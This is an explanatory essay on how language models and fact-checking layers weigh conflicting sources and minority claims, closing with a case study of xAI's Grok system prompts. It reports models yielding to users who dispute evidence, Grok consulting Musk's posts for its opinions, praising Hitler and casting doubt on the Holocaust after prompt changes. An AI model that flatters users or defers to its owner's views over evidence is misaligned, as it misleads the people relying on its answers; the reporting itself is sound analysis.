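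However, 486 of the 611 claims are false, so a program that always answers "no" would also score 80%. Ge and colleagues therefore also report the macro-F1 score, which gives the true and the false claims equal weight. Voting came last or nearly last on this measure, at about 46 out of 100. The two scores imply that each model, when it voted, accepted only 2 of the 125 true claims.

The voting models accepted at most 2 of the 486 false claims, and nearly all their errors were true claims that they rejected. Ge and colleagues argue that voting amplifies misinformation when the search results contain too much of it, which can happen but doesn't explain these results. One possible reason for the rejections is that a paragraph that merely fails to confirm a claim counts as a vote against it. If so, the insurer's claim book could be outvoted even by pages that never mention the fire.

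### Adding information about the sources

In the mill calculation, the single document wins because it is more reliable. Ge and colleagues tried to give their models this kind of information. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the factual record and political bias of news outlets, and introduced them at different points in the process. One method removed low-rated sources before the ranking. Another added a credibility score to the relevance score of each paragraph:

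score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much credibility counts. A third left the search alone and printed a description of the source next to each paragraph, so that the model could take it into account when it answered. The results on the 611 claims, for two of the three models, were:

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: F1 | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
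| None | 71.4% | 66.1 | 77.6% | 70.8 |
| Remove low-rated sources | 71.5% | 66.3 | 77.7% | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking | 67.8% | 62.8 | 75.1% | 67.8 |
| Describe the source to the model | 73.2% | 68.0 | 79.9% | 73.1 |

Only the descriptions helped, by about two points. Adding credibility to the ranking made the answers worse, probably because the most credible outlet often doesn't have the most relevant paragraph. For example, a page from a respected newspaper that mentions the mill in passing would push out the claim book. Passing ten paragraphs to the model instead of five didn't help either.

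The task is difficult partly because credibility is hard to judge. Media Bias/Fact Check considers some of the misleading sources unreliable, but the people who checked the dataset rated about 70% of those as trustworthy. They also confirmed a real conflict in only 287 of the 611 cases that GPT-4 had flagged. In a small test on 20 claims, four language researchers were right about half the time, whether or not they saw the ratings, and often answered that they were unsure.

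The ratings also apply to outlets rather than individual claims, and an insurer's claims records or a new researcher's first paper have no rating. A system that relies on such ratings adopts the raters' judgment, just as a system with hand-written rules about facts adopts the judgment of whoever wrote them. Instructions to discount media sources, such as Grok's, reverse the preference without adding evidence about the particular claim. Still, a model that sees a description of the source and keeps the document can at least compare the source's record with the document's contents.

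### One agent for each document

Another approach is to keep the larger group of documents from influencing how the model first reads the smaller one. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each document to a separate copy of the same model, which answers the question from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The other copies read the summary and may revise their answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if no answers change. Four websites that agree still produce four matching answers, but the copy that has the claim book forms its first answer without seeing them.

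The researchers designed the method for two kinds of disagreement between documents. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player and another 1956 for the computer scientist, and a good answer includes both. A third document that gives 1998 for the basketball player is wrong, and the answer should leave that date out. Their dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions. On average, each comes with 3.8 documents that support a correct answer and 1.7 that are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

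The gains varied a lot. On FaithEval, an existing set of questions that each have one correct answer and some subtly altered documents, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 27% with all the documents in a single prompt to 43% with separate agents. On RAMDocs, it improved only from 33% to 34%. The FaithEval results also show that conflicting documents can make a model less accurate than having no documents. GPT-4o-mini answered 31% of the questions correctly without documents, 21% with all of them in one prompt, and 39% with separate agents.

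Two further tests on RAMDocs, with 200 questions each, varied the number of documents supporting an answer. In the first, both answers were correct, but one had a single supporting document and the other had one, two or three. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama's score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model increasingly omitted the answer with less support. Using separate agents reduced this loss. In the second test, two correct answers had one supporting document each, and up to three other documents supported a false answer. The single-prompt score fell by 46%. Separate agents also did worse as the number of false documents increased, but they still scored higher than the single prompt.

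The first test is the best evidence that a model can keep a minority answer if the system stops the majority from overriding it. But both answers in that test were true, so the model only had to include both rather than choose between them. When it does have to choose, the aggregator has only the documents and its own memory. The false documents were made by replacing a correct name or date with a plausible alternative, so a model that remembers the original fact can more easily spot the change. If a true claim contradicts what most people have written, the model's memory would make it less likely to accept the correct document. Separate agents would ensure that the correct document is considered, but they would do the same for a forged one.

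### Documents against memory

A model can keep its answer from memory even when all the documents contradict it. In Naphade's 200-question test, where every document opposed the model's initial answer, about a third of the answers didn't change when the documents were distinct. Documents may affect larger models less, but this is less certain than the paper suggests. Naphade reports that documents shifted DeepSeek-R1-8B's probabilities by 0.075 on average, ten times the 0.0074 shift for Llama-3.1-70B. But the curve Naphade fitted to ten models of different sizes predicts a shift of about 0.12 for a 70-billion-parameter model and only about a quarter more for an 8-billion-parameter one. The two results can't both describe the effect of size, and the fitted curve is the more cautious estimate.

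Ponkshe and colleagues tried to reduce models' reliance on memory from the start of training. Developers usually teach a model to search only after it has learned to predict ordinary text. In their method, search-native pretraining, a small model first marks places in the training documents where a search would help to predict what comes next, such as just before a date. The software inserts a query and the search results at each place. The new model then learns to write the queries and continue the original document, but it is not trained to reproduce the search results. Training therefore does less to make it memorise facts that it can look up.

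They trained models with up to 3.3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models that had used about the same amount of computing. With search, the new models did better than the ordinary ones on a group of eight question-answering tests, but without it they did worse.

To test how closely the models follow what they read, the researchers took 1,000 facts from the training text and prepared two versions of the evidence for each. One supported the fact, such as Albert Einstein's birth in 1879, and the other was edited to support a wrong value, such as 1889. The search-trained models moved further towards the supplied value than the ordinary models did, whether that value was right or wrong.

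The researchers describe this as an advantage, and for outdated facts it is one. A search-trained model that had learned 1874 as the year of the mill fire would be more likely to change its answer to 1878 if the search returned the claim book. But it would also be more likely to adopt the wrong year, 1884, if the search returned only a careless website. Its answer depends more on the search results and less on the training text, so a correct minority document helps only if the search returns it. The fact test didn't put true and false documents in the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether search-trained models are any better at choosing between them.

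### Users who dispute the evidence

The user is another source of claims, and models often give the user too much weight. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, official reports in which scientists rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters had to give the scientists' rating. Some prompts contained only the claim. Others added the evidence, then the research gaps, and finally the scientists' explanation of their confidence.

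The researchers then added a user who disagreed. The user either stated a wrong rating as a personal belief, asked sceptically whether the model was sure, or reported that other researchers thought differently. The wrong rating was always at the far end of the scale, so for most claims the user argued for "low". With the appeal to other researchers, four of the models gave the correct rating this often:

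| Material in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 4.3% | 7.4% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
| Plus evidence | 38.1% | 26.6% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Plus research gaps | 35.8% | 29.2% | 11.7% | 19.4% |
| Plus explanation of confidence | 58.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |

Without a user's objection, Mistral had scored 52.9% from the claim alone. Evidence made Mistral and Qwen somewhat less likely to give in to the objection, but it made Gemma and Llama more likely to, and the list of research gaps increased that effect. Acknowledging what scientists don't know seems to have pushed these models toward agreeing with the user. This is a particular problem for minority views, because an honest paper that challenges a consensus usually lists its own weaknesses.

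The last row offers limited reassurance because the explanation often states the rating in words, so the models could have copied it. A program that always answered "high" would also do about as well as these models, since 54% of the claims have that rating. This probably also explains why the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure.

The experiment may overstate how easily users persuade models. The objections in the published prompts end with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that changed its answer may have been following an instruction. The users were also always wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that yields to anyone from one that listens to good objections.

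Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That’s a Problem!*, tested whether models favour a passage from the user over retrieved material, both when the user's passage is false and when it is true. They took passages from Wikipedia, changed the answer in a copy and had a model reword the text. They then put one version in the user's message and the other in the retrieved material. All six models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, followed a false passage more often when it came from the user, up to three times as often. A true passage was also better at correcting an error when it came from the user. The wording may have contributed here too, because the user's message included an instruction to read the passage and answer from it.

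A user with a correct minority view could therefore get the model to agree quite easily, but the agreement would do little to confirm the view, because a user with a false view could get it too. Li and colleagues asked five of the models which of the two passages was more credible and told them where each came from. The models were right between 49% and 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Given only the true passage, they answered at least 88% of the questions correctly, which suggests that they understood the passages well enough but couldn't tell which one to believe.

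Li and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a step that finds conflicting sentences, searches Google for each disputed fact and identifies the more credible passage for the model. This works well for altered Wikipedia passages because many web pages have the original facts. For the mill fire, the extra search would probably return the same four websites.

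## Fact-checking layers and coded rules when no source contains the claim

Retrieval gives a model documents before it answers. A fact-checking layer then removes or corrects statements in the finished answer that its sources don't support. This catches many errors, but the layer will also find no support for a true statement that nobody has written down.

### How a fact-checking layer works

Suppose a chatbot has written, "The town's mill opened in 1820. It burned down in 1878." A fact-checking layer first splits the text into single claims and rewrites each one so that it can stand alone, turning the second sentence into "The town's mill burned down in 1878". It then searches for evidence on each claim and labels the claim supported if the documents back it, refuted if they contradict it, or not found if they do neither. It keeps the supported claims and deletes, revises or flags the others,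 depending on its developers' policy.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, is an influential early example. It scores an answer but doesn't edit it. A language model splits the answer into claims, clarifies vague references and drops irrelevant claims. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), SAFE then runs up to five rounds of Google searches per claim and judges whether the results support the claim, contradict it or are irrelevant to it. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators 72% of the time and was judged correct in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements.

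Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested SAFE on harder material, using 621 sentences from research reports that AI agents had written on subjects such as public health and environmental engineering. With GPT-4.1, SAFE correctly judged whether the literature supported a sentence in 55.9% of cases. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% with the same model and 87.2% with GPT-5. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, retrieves several documents and asks follow-up questions about the details in each. With GPT-4.1, it cost about $1.16 per claim.

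About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have been more accurate than SAFE. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported sentences, partly because it often answered "unsupported" when its search failed. DeepFact-Eval recognised 88% of them, but the published figures imply that it also accepted slightly more of the unsupported sentences, roughly a quarter compared with about a fifth for SAFE. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because the experts reviewed its verdicts and evidence while setting the final labels.

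### A true claim that no source contains

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call a claim "ungrounded" if the retrieved documents don't support it, and they note that it may still be true. Many tests don't separate unsupported claims from false ones. Huang and colleagues, for example, merged contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class when they scored the checkers.

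Whether a fact-checking layer passes only supported claims or blocks only refuted ones matters a great deal for discovery. Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims that no source contains, and 20 of them are true. A layer of the second kind blocks 300 of the false claims because they contradict its sources.

| Policy | Claims passed | True claims passed | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
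| Pass only supported claims | 0 | 0 | – |
| Block only refuted claims | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |

The first layer rejects all 20 discoveries, but it still scores 98% on accuracy, the usual measure, because it correctly rejects the other 980 of the 1,000 claims. The second layer keeps all 20 discoveries but also passes 34 false claims for each one. Its output is useless to a reader who wants facts, but it would help a laboratory somewhat by reducing the average number of tests needed to find a true claim from 50 to 35.

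How much the label "not found" says about a claim depends on how likely a true claim of that kind is to be in the sources. In terms of odds,

odds after "not found" = odds before × P(not found | true) / P(not found | false)

Suppose 90% of the court decisions that a chatbot cites are real, and a legal database contains 99% of real decisions and no invented ones. The odds that a citation is real start at 9 to 1. If the database doesn't contain it, they fall to 9 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.09, a probability of about 8%, and the layer should block the citation. But no source contains a true claim that is new to the world, so P(not found | true) is 1, and a "not found" label can't lower the odds that the claim is true. In the example with 1,000 claims, the label raises the odds slightly, because some of the false claims are labeled as refuted instead.

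A missing source also doesn't make a claim new. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) checked claims in the main text of Wikipedia articles about 1,485 people against the cited sources that were machine-readable. In the part of the data they analysed, those sources did not support 26.5% of the claims. Some of these claims may be wrong, but many articles rely heavily on books and paywalled journalism. A layer that required accessible support would delete well-documented facts along with the errors. The percentage is approximate because GPT-4o-mini judged the claims, though it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

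Real checkers also don't reliably return "not found" when they should. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several checkers 300 claims with the relevant evidence removed, leaving only passages people had written for other claims on related topics. The checkers still labeled 7% to 14% of the claims supported, refuted or conflicting. At that rate, 70 to 140 of the 1,000 unsourced claims would get a verdict without proper evidence. Some of those verdicts could be right, since a model may have learned the fact in training or one of the other passages may be relevant to the claim.

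With the evidence present, the opposite error was common. A 27-billion-parameter model answered "not enough information" for 151 of the 300 claims, though this was correct for only 38 of them. A 9-billion-parameter model from the same family gave that answer for 93 claims and got more right overall, 186 against 156. The best single method, which asked the smaller model five times with the passages reordered and took the majority verdict, got 196 right. The researchers ran compressed versions of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the leading commercial models may well do better.

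### How a correct minority claim comes to be refuted

In the mill example, the chatbot's draft gives the right year, 1878. The layer searches for the fire, finds the four local-history websites that give 1874 and misses the insurer's claim book. It labels the claim refuted, and if its policy is to revise, it changes the year to 1874 and can cite four sources for the error. The worked example with 1,000 claims excluded this possibility because it treated every refuted claim as false. If the layer had also refuted 5 of the 20 true claims, only 15 would have remained.

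The result also depends on how the layer turns documents into a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues tested one method, which they call a Tribunal, in which one model quotes passages for or against the claim and another looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage, and a third model judges what the quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to help. The claim counts as refuted if at least one accepted quotation contradicts it and none supports it. If the claim book were missing, a single website with the wrong year would therefore be enough for the Tribunal to count 1878 as refuted.

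Even when given both sides, the checkers seldom identified a dispute. Professional fact-checkers had judged the evidence to be conflicting for 45 of the 300 claims. The smaller model correctly identified 7 of these, the larger one identified 1, and no version of the Tribunal identified any.

Jenkins and Cardei's method scores how strongly each passage supports a claim and how strongly it contradicts it, then returns separate sets of supporting and refuting passages. One test claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. Two versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph give 40,625 and 40,627, and the method returns one as support and the other as refutation. It sets its cut-off scores using labelled examples. If new claims resemble those examples and the search has found at least one supporting passage, the support set has a chosen probability, such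 as 90%, of including one. The same holds for refuting passages.

A human reviewer can then read both sides, which gives a minority claim a fair hearing. The automatic verdict is less reliable. When both sets contain something, the method compares the best score on each side:

margin = highest support score − highest contradiction score

Four websites therefore count no more than one, but clear wording makes a large difference. The scores measure only what a passage says, regardless of whether its author was in a position to know. If "The old mill burned down in 1874" gets a contradiction score of 0.95 and the claim book's "Harker premises, total loss, Nov. 1878" gets a support score of 0.60, the margin is −0.35 and the verdict is "refuted".

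In a small trial with live retrieval, the method did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence for or against them. Most of the claims in that trial were odd statements about missing context, so the result isn't a good estimate of a normal error rate, but it shows that cut-offs fitted to one collection can fail on another.

The labels used to judge checkers are also fallible. Huang and colleagues hid sentences with known answers among those they gave to specialists with PhD-level expertise. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of these correctly. Answering "unsupported" every time would have scored over 80%, because most of the sentences contained a deliberately inserted error. After three further rounds in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI agents, the specialists reached 90.9%. The researchers therefore treat each label as a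 current consensus that a checker can challenge with better evidence. Such a challenge can establish a minority claim only if the evidence for it is already in the literature, since Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their system reviews published work and doesn't run experiments.

### Rules written in logic

A system can check claims against facts and rules that people have written in formal logic, instead of searching documents. The best-known attempt to do this for general knowledge is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Over the following decades, his team wrote millions of common-sense statements by hand, and software drew conclusions from them. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, which can contradict one another as long as each is internally consistent. An editor can therefore store a minority theory next to the standard one, but somebody still has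 to decide which applies to a question.

Systems with coded rules can produce statements that nobody has written down. Suppose ten measuring stations stand along a river, and the records contain only nine facts about their order: station 1 is directly upstream of station 2, station 2 is directly upstream of station 3, and so on. A programmer adds the rule that if A is upstream of B and B is upstream of C, then A is upstream of C. The program can then derive 36 more statements, such as "Station 2 is upstream of station 9", which may not appear in any document.

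In *PAGR*, a mathematical design for retrieval systems, Wang and Wu (2026) describe this process in general terms. Let E be the set of recorded facts and let T be the operation that adds everything the rules yield in one step. Applying T repeatedly gives a growing series of sets

E ⊆ T(E) ⊆ T(T(E)) ⊆ …

which stops growing after finitely many steps, because a finite database allows only finitely many statements. If every fact in E is true and every rule is valid, then everything in the final set is true. The theorem guarantees nothing if a fact or a rule is wrong. If stations 6 to 10 are actually on a different river, the record that puts station 5 upstream of station 6 is false, and so are 24 of the 36 derived statements.

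Deduction can thus add to what people know, but it can't reach a truth that doesn't follow from the facts and rules. For example, it can't establish how deep the water is at station 4, because nothing in the river records implies the depth. It can still produce a lot of new knowledge, since a consequence can be very hard to find, as with OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof.

Wang and Wu give every statement one of three statuses. A statement is "base" if an admitted source states it, "derived" if it follows by the rules and comes with a proof that a program can check, and "hypothesis" if it is only a model's suggestion. Only new evidence or a derivation can promote a hypothesis, however confident a model is. This handles a true claim that no source contains better than deleting it would, because the system can keep the claim as a hypothesis until someone tests it. Wang and Wu use "ground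 truth" to mean what is certified under a stated evidence protocol and set of rules, "not metaphysical truth". The system would therefore still treat a false statement from an admitted source as ground truth and withhold that status from a correct minority claim whose source is outside the protocol.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a system called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks answers against logical rules. AWS previewed it in December 2024, and in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) it promises mathematically rigorous guarantees that answers keep to the customer's rules. The customer's experts write a policy, such as a company's rules on leave, and the system stores it as formal logic. A language model then translates each answer into the same logic, and software checks whether the answer follows from the policy. Plain-language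 rules in a prompt, such as Grok's instructions to distrust the mainstream, come with no such guarantee.

CloudThat, a consultancy, gives the example of a policy under which a day is a day off if it falls on a weekend or is a public holiday. If a chatbot says that a Thursday is a day off because it is a public holiday, the result is "valid". Suppose the company also closes on 24 December, a working day elsewhere, but nobody has added this to the policy. If the chatbot correctly says that staff have that day off, the result is "satisfiable", the logical counterpart of "not found", because the policy neither implies nor contradicts the answer. If the policy limited days off to weekends and public holidays, the same correct answer would be "invalid", and a system that blocks invalid answers would suppress it.

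The guarantee also doesn't cover the translation into logic, because a language model does that part. AWS advises customers to test both the rules and the translation with sample questions. When confidence in a translation is too low, the system reports the answer as ambiguous instead of judging it, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*.

### Models that check facts from memory

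Some fact-checking layers skip the search for certain claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, a successor to SAFE that saves time by accepting the model's own judgment when the model is confident enough, so those claims are checked only against the model's memory.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how well this works. They trained eight openly available models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the name of the cure for an invented disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. They tested generation by asking the models for the cure, and verification by naming a right or wrong cure and asking whether it was correct.

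The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model can therefore help check an answer it couldn't have generated. But these facts were in the training data, so the models were recognizing them rather than discovering them.

The researchers then changed the training sentences to name a different cure, as if it had replaced the first. The models soon gave the new cure when asked an open question and almost stopped giving the old one, but they often confirmed both when asked about each separately. The new sentences never said that the old cure was wrong, and real updates often don't either. A fact-checking layer that relied on such a model could therefore approve an outdated claim and its correction in the same answer.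 Asking the model an open question and comparing its answer with the claim would have avoided this in the experiment, but the ability to answer open questions also fades first.

Larger commercial models showed a weaker form of the same problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given place in the weekly US music chart when that song had held the same place the week before or after. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

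The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each proposal independently. It would accept only the right score in 70% of disputes, only the wrong one in 2%, both in 10%, and neither in 18%. More reasoning before the answer made little difference to overall accuracy.

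The models did worst on facts that people seldom write about. They did better on share prices than on basketball scores, and worst of all on old lottery numbers. A model can't recognise a claim that no text contains. It may still be able to reason about whether the claim is plausible, but these tests deliberately used facts that require no reasoning.

A second model isn't a fully independent check either. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were each right about more than 90% of share prices, but they failed on the same ones more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent. So agreement between two models is weaker evidence than their separate accuracies suggest.

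### The case for fact-checking layers

Fact-checking layers are meant to reduce errors, not to discover anything, so none of this makes them a failure, and there is a real need for them. In *GauntletScore*, a company's report on its own checker, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) cite a test from October 2026 in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% when summarising a supplied document. They also cite a public database of 2,292 court cases that involved AI-fabricated or suspect material. In one case, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious.

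Even an imperfect checker can help a lot. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models, which accepted about 89% of the claims that a document supported and caught about 67% of those it didn't. If an answer contained 90 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, such a checker would keep about 80 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, reducing the unsupported share from 10% to about 4%. But it would also remove about 10 supported claims to catch about 7 unsupported ones.

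Hobbs and Hinson tried to reduce that problem by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agreed on it. In a sample of about 3,000 claims, their system wrongly rejected fewer supported claims than the strictest of its three models alone, but it also caught fewer unsupported ones. There was no significant difference in balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims accepted and the percentage of unsupported claims caught.

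Whether to withhold a claim that no source contains depends on the use. A pharmacy chatbot should give only doses that an approved source contains, and it loses very little by withholding a new idea about dosing. A research group looking for new drugs has good reason to keep claims labelled "not found" if it can afford to test them.

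## Grok's instructions to distrust the mainstream

Companies usually write their rules about facts in ordinary language rather than in the formal logic that AWS uses. A well-documented example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people can use on its own or address in posts on Musk's social network, X. Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) reports that when xAI presented Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk promised it would put truth ahead of political correctness. Within five months, Grok had received instructions to ignore certain sources, to raise a political topic, to assume that the media are biased and to make "politically incorrect" claims.

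### What a system prompt does

A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message to direct a chatbot's answers. Changing it can change the answers immediately, without further training, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. However, the model may follow an instruction in the prompt only weakly, or apply it in cases the developer didn't intend.

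### Musk, Trump and South Africa

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

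The instruction excludes sources based on what they conclude. Suppose Grok finds ten articles, of which six name Musk as the worst offender and four name a foreign news site. After Grok drops the six, the foreign site looks like the undisputed answer. Under this instruction, Grok couldn't name Musk even if all the evidence pointed to him.

In the next incident, on 14 May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement reproduced by the technology news site VentureBeat, xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed the X bot's prompt so that it would give "a specific response on a political topic". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) explains that no evidence supports the claim that South Africa organised killings of white farmers. One reply it quotes described the claim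 as "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined". At least in that reply, the changed prompt led Grok to raise the topic but not to endorse the claim.

xAI then promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first published version called Grok "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report in The Verge. It also warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In the same week, Grok answered that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust "without primary evidence". Historians have a great deal of primary evidence for that figure. The timing doesn't prove that the instruction caused the answer, but a model that doubts a well-established figure without looking up the evidence is following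 such an instruction to the letter.

### The July 2025 lines

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the published prompt again. For questions about current events, subjective claims or statistics, it told Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated".

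Read literally, the line about the media covers only viewpoints, not the facts journalists report, and most subjective viewpoints are biased in some way. But it singles out the media. According to The Independent, Grok 3 also drew on popular X posts to answer questions about the news, and the line doesn't require Grok to assume that the viewpoints in those posts are biased.

On 8 July, a user asked Grok which 20th-century figure would best deal with what it had called anti-white hate, and it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line. AI Central's *How Grok was Freed* reproduces the change. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows the prompts on his blog, at first guessed that the two new lines had caused the problem.

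xAI blamed other instructions. It reported that it had run ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see which ones matter, and had identified three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in the thread. Musk put it more briefly, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

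This explanation is plausible, because Grok posted some of the worst replies in threads where users were provoking it. It would mean that the published line on media bias was not the main cause. But xAI's statement gives no results from the ablations, so outsiders can't check them. Willison found that the instructions xAI blamed were not in the prompts it had published, despite its promise in May. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a small prompt change doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, Grok's training is partly at fault. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) mentions a rogue employee, but that resembles xAI's explanation for February, not July.

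### Searches for Musk's views

Grok 4 came out on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions. When one user asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that it also looked up his views when asked about abortion and US immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

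No line in the published prompt told Grok to look up Musk's views. Willison suggests that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it treated "What do you think?" as a question about its owner. Grok's response to different wording supports this explanation. When users asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", it cited a range of sources and compared the arguments. The searches also varied between runs. In one, Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine", according to aggregoctt's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, a copy of an Ars Technica report. eWeek gives a conflicting account, in which a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts.

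xAI called the behaviour wrong for a truth-seeking AI and revised the prompt on 15 July. The new text requires answers to "stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, it adds that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". That exclusion has a specific reason. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme.

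These lines are the latest wording that Willison documents. In August 2026 the collection of prompts was still public under the company's new name, SpaceXAI. Willison points out that staff updated the collection by hand in 2025, so it may not match the prompts Grok uses.

Grok's answers still favoured Musk after its instructions called for independent analysis. In November 2025, it rated him a better role model than Jesus Christ and predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, reports that Musk claimed users had tricked the chatbot, while others suspected its training was the cause. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok è un caso*, the public prompt file did not name Musk but mentioned the preferences of Grok's "creators".

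### Conclusions, sources and evidence

xAI's rules fix three different things. A conclusion rule fixes what to answer, as xAI says the May change did. The evidence then has no influence, so the answer is true only if the person who wrote the rule happened to be right.

A source rule specifies which sources to exclude or discount but leaves the answer open. The line about media bias and the later line about Grok's identity are both source rules. Such a rule can improve answers if the sources it excludes are unreliable on the subject. The February instruction was written as a source rule, but it excluded sources based on their conclusion, so it worked as a conclusion rule.

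Of the July lines, only the evidence rule, which requires politically incorrect claims to be "well substantiated", could in principle let through a correct minority view and stop a false one. But xAI supplied no procedure for applying it. The line does not specify how much evidence is enough, whether two reports that copy each other count as one, or what to do when good sources disagree. The same model that generates a claim also assesses whether it is substantiated, and no separate program blocks the reply if it isn't.

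Nearby lines in the prompt did require Grok to do some checking, by looking for primary sources and opening web pages to "verify all points of information you get from search". This checks only whether a source supports a claim, so a claim from a page that denies the Holocaust would pass. Grok's replies also had to stay under 450 characters, which left little room to show readers the evidence.

xAI could have turned the phrase into a procedure, for example by requiring two independent primary sources for each claim and having a program withhold any reply without them. Such a check would still depend on a model to decide which sources are independent, and it would block a true claim that no source contains. But readers could at least see why a claim had passed.

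### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured how the changes affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API. They ran the questions with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates and compared the answers. Because the questions stayed the same, this shows the effect of the prompts better than comparing old posts on X.

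The Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), reported that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions (at least 21) had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. It also reported that answers to about a third (roughly 14), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update just after the Hitler posts shifted the answers clearly to the left and that xAI reversed it within days.

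The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. This comparison is the best evidence that the slant came from the prompts and not only from the model's training. "Neutral" is relative, because the Times also cited studies in which ChatGPT and Gemini lean left.

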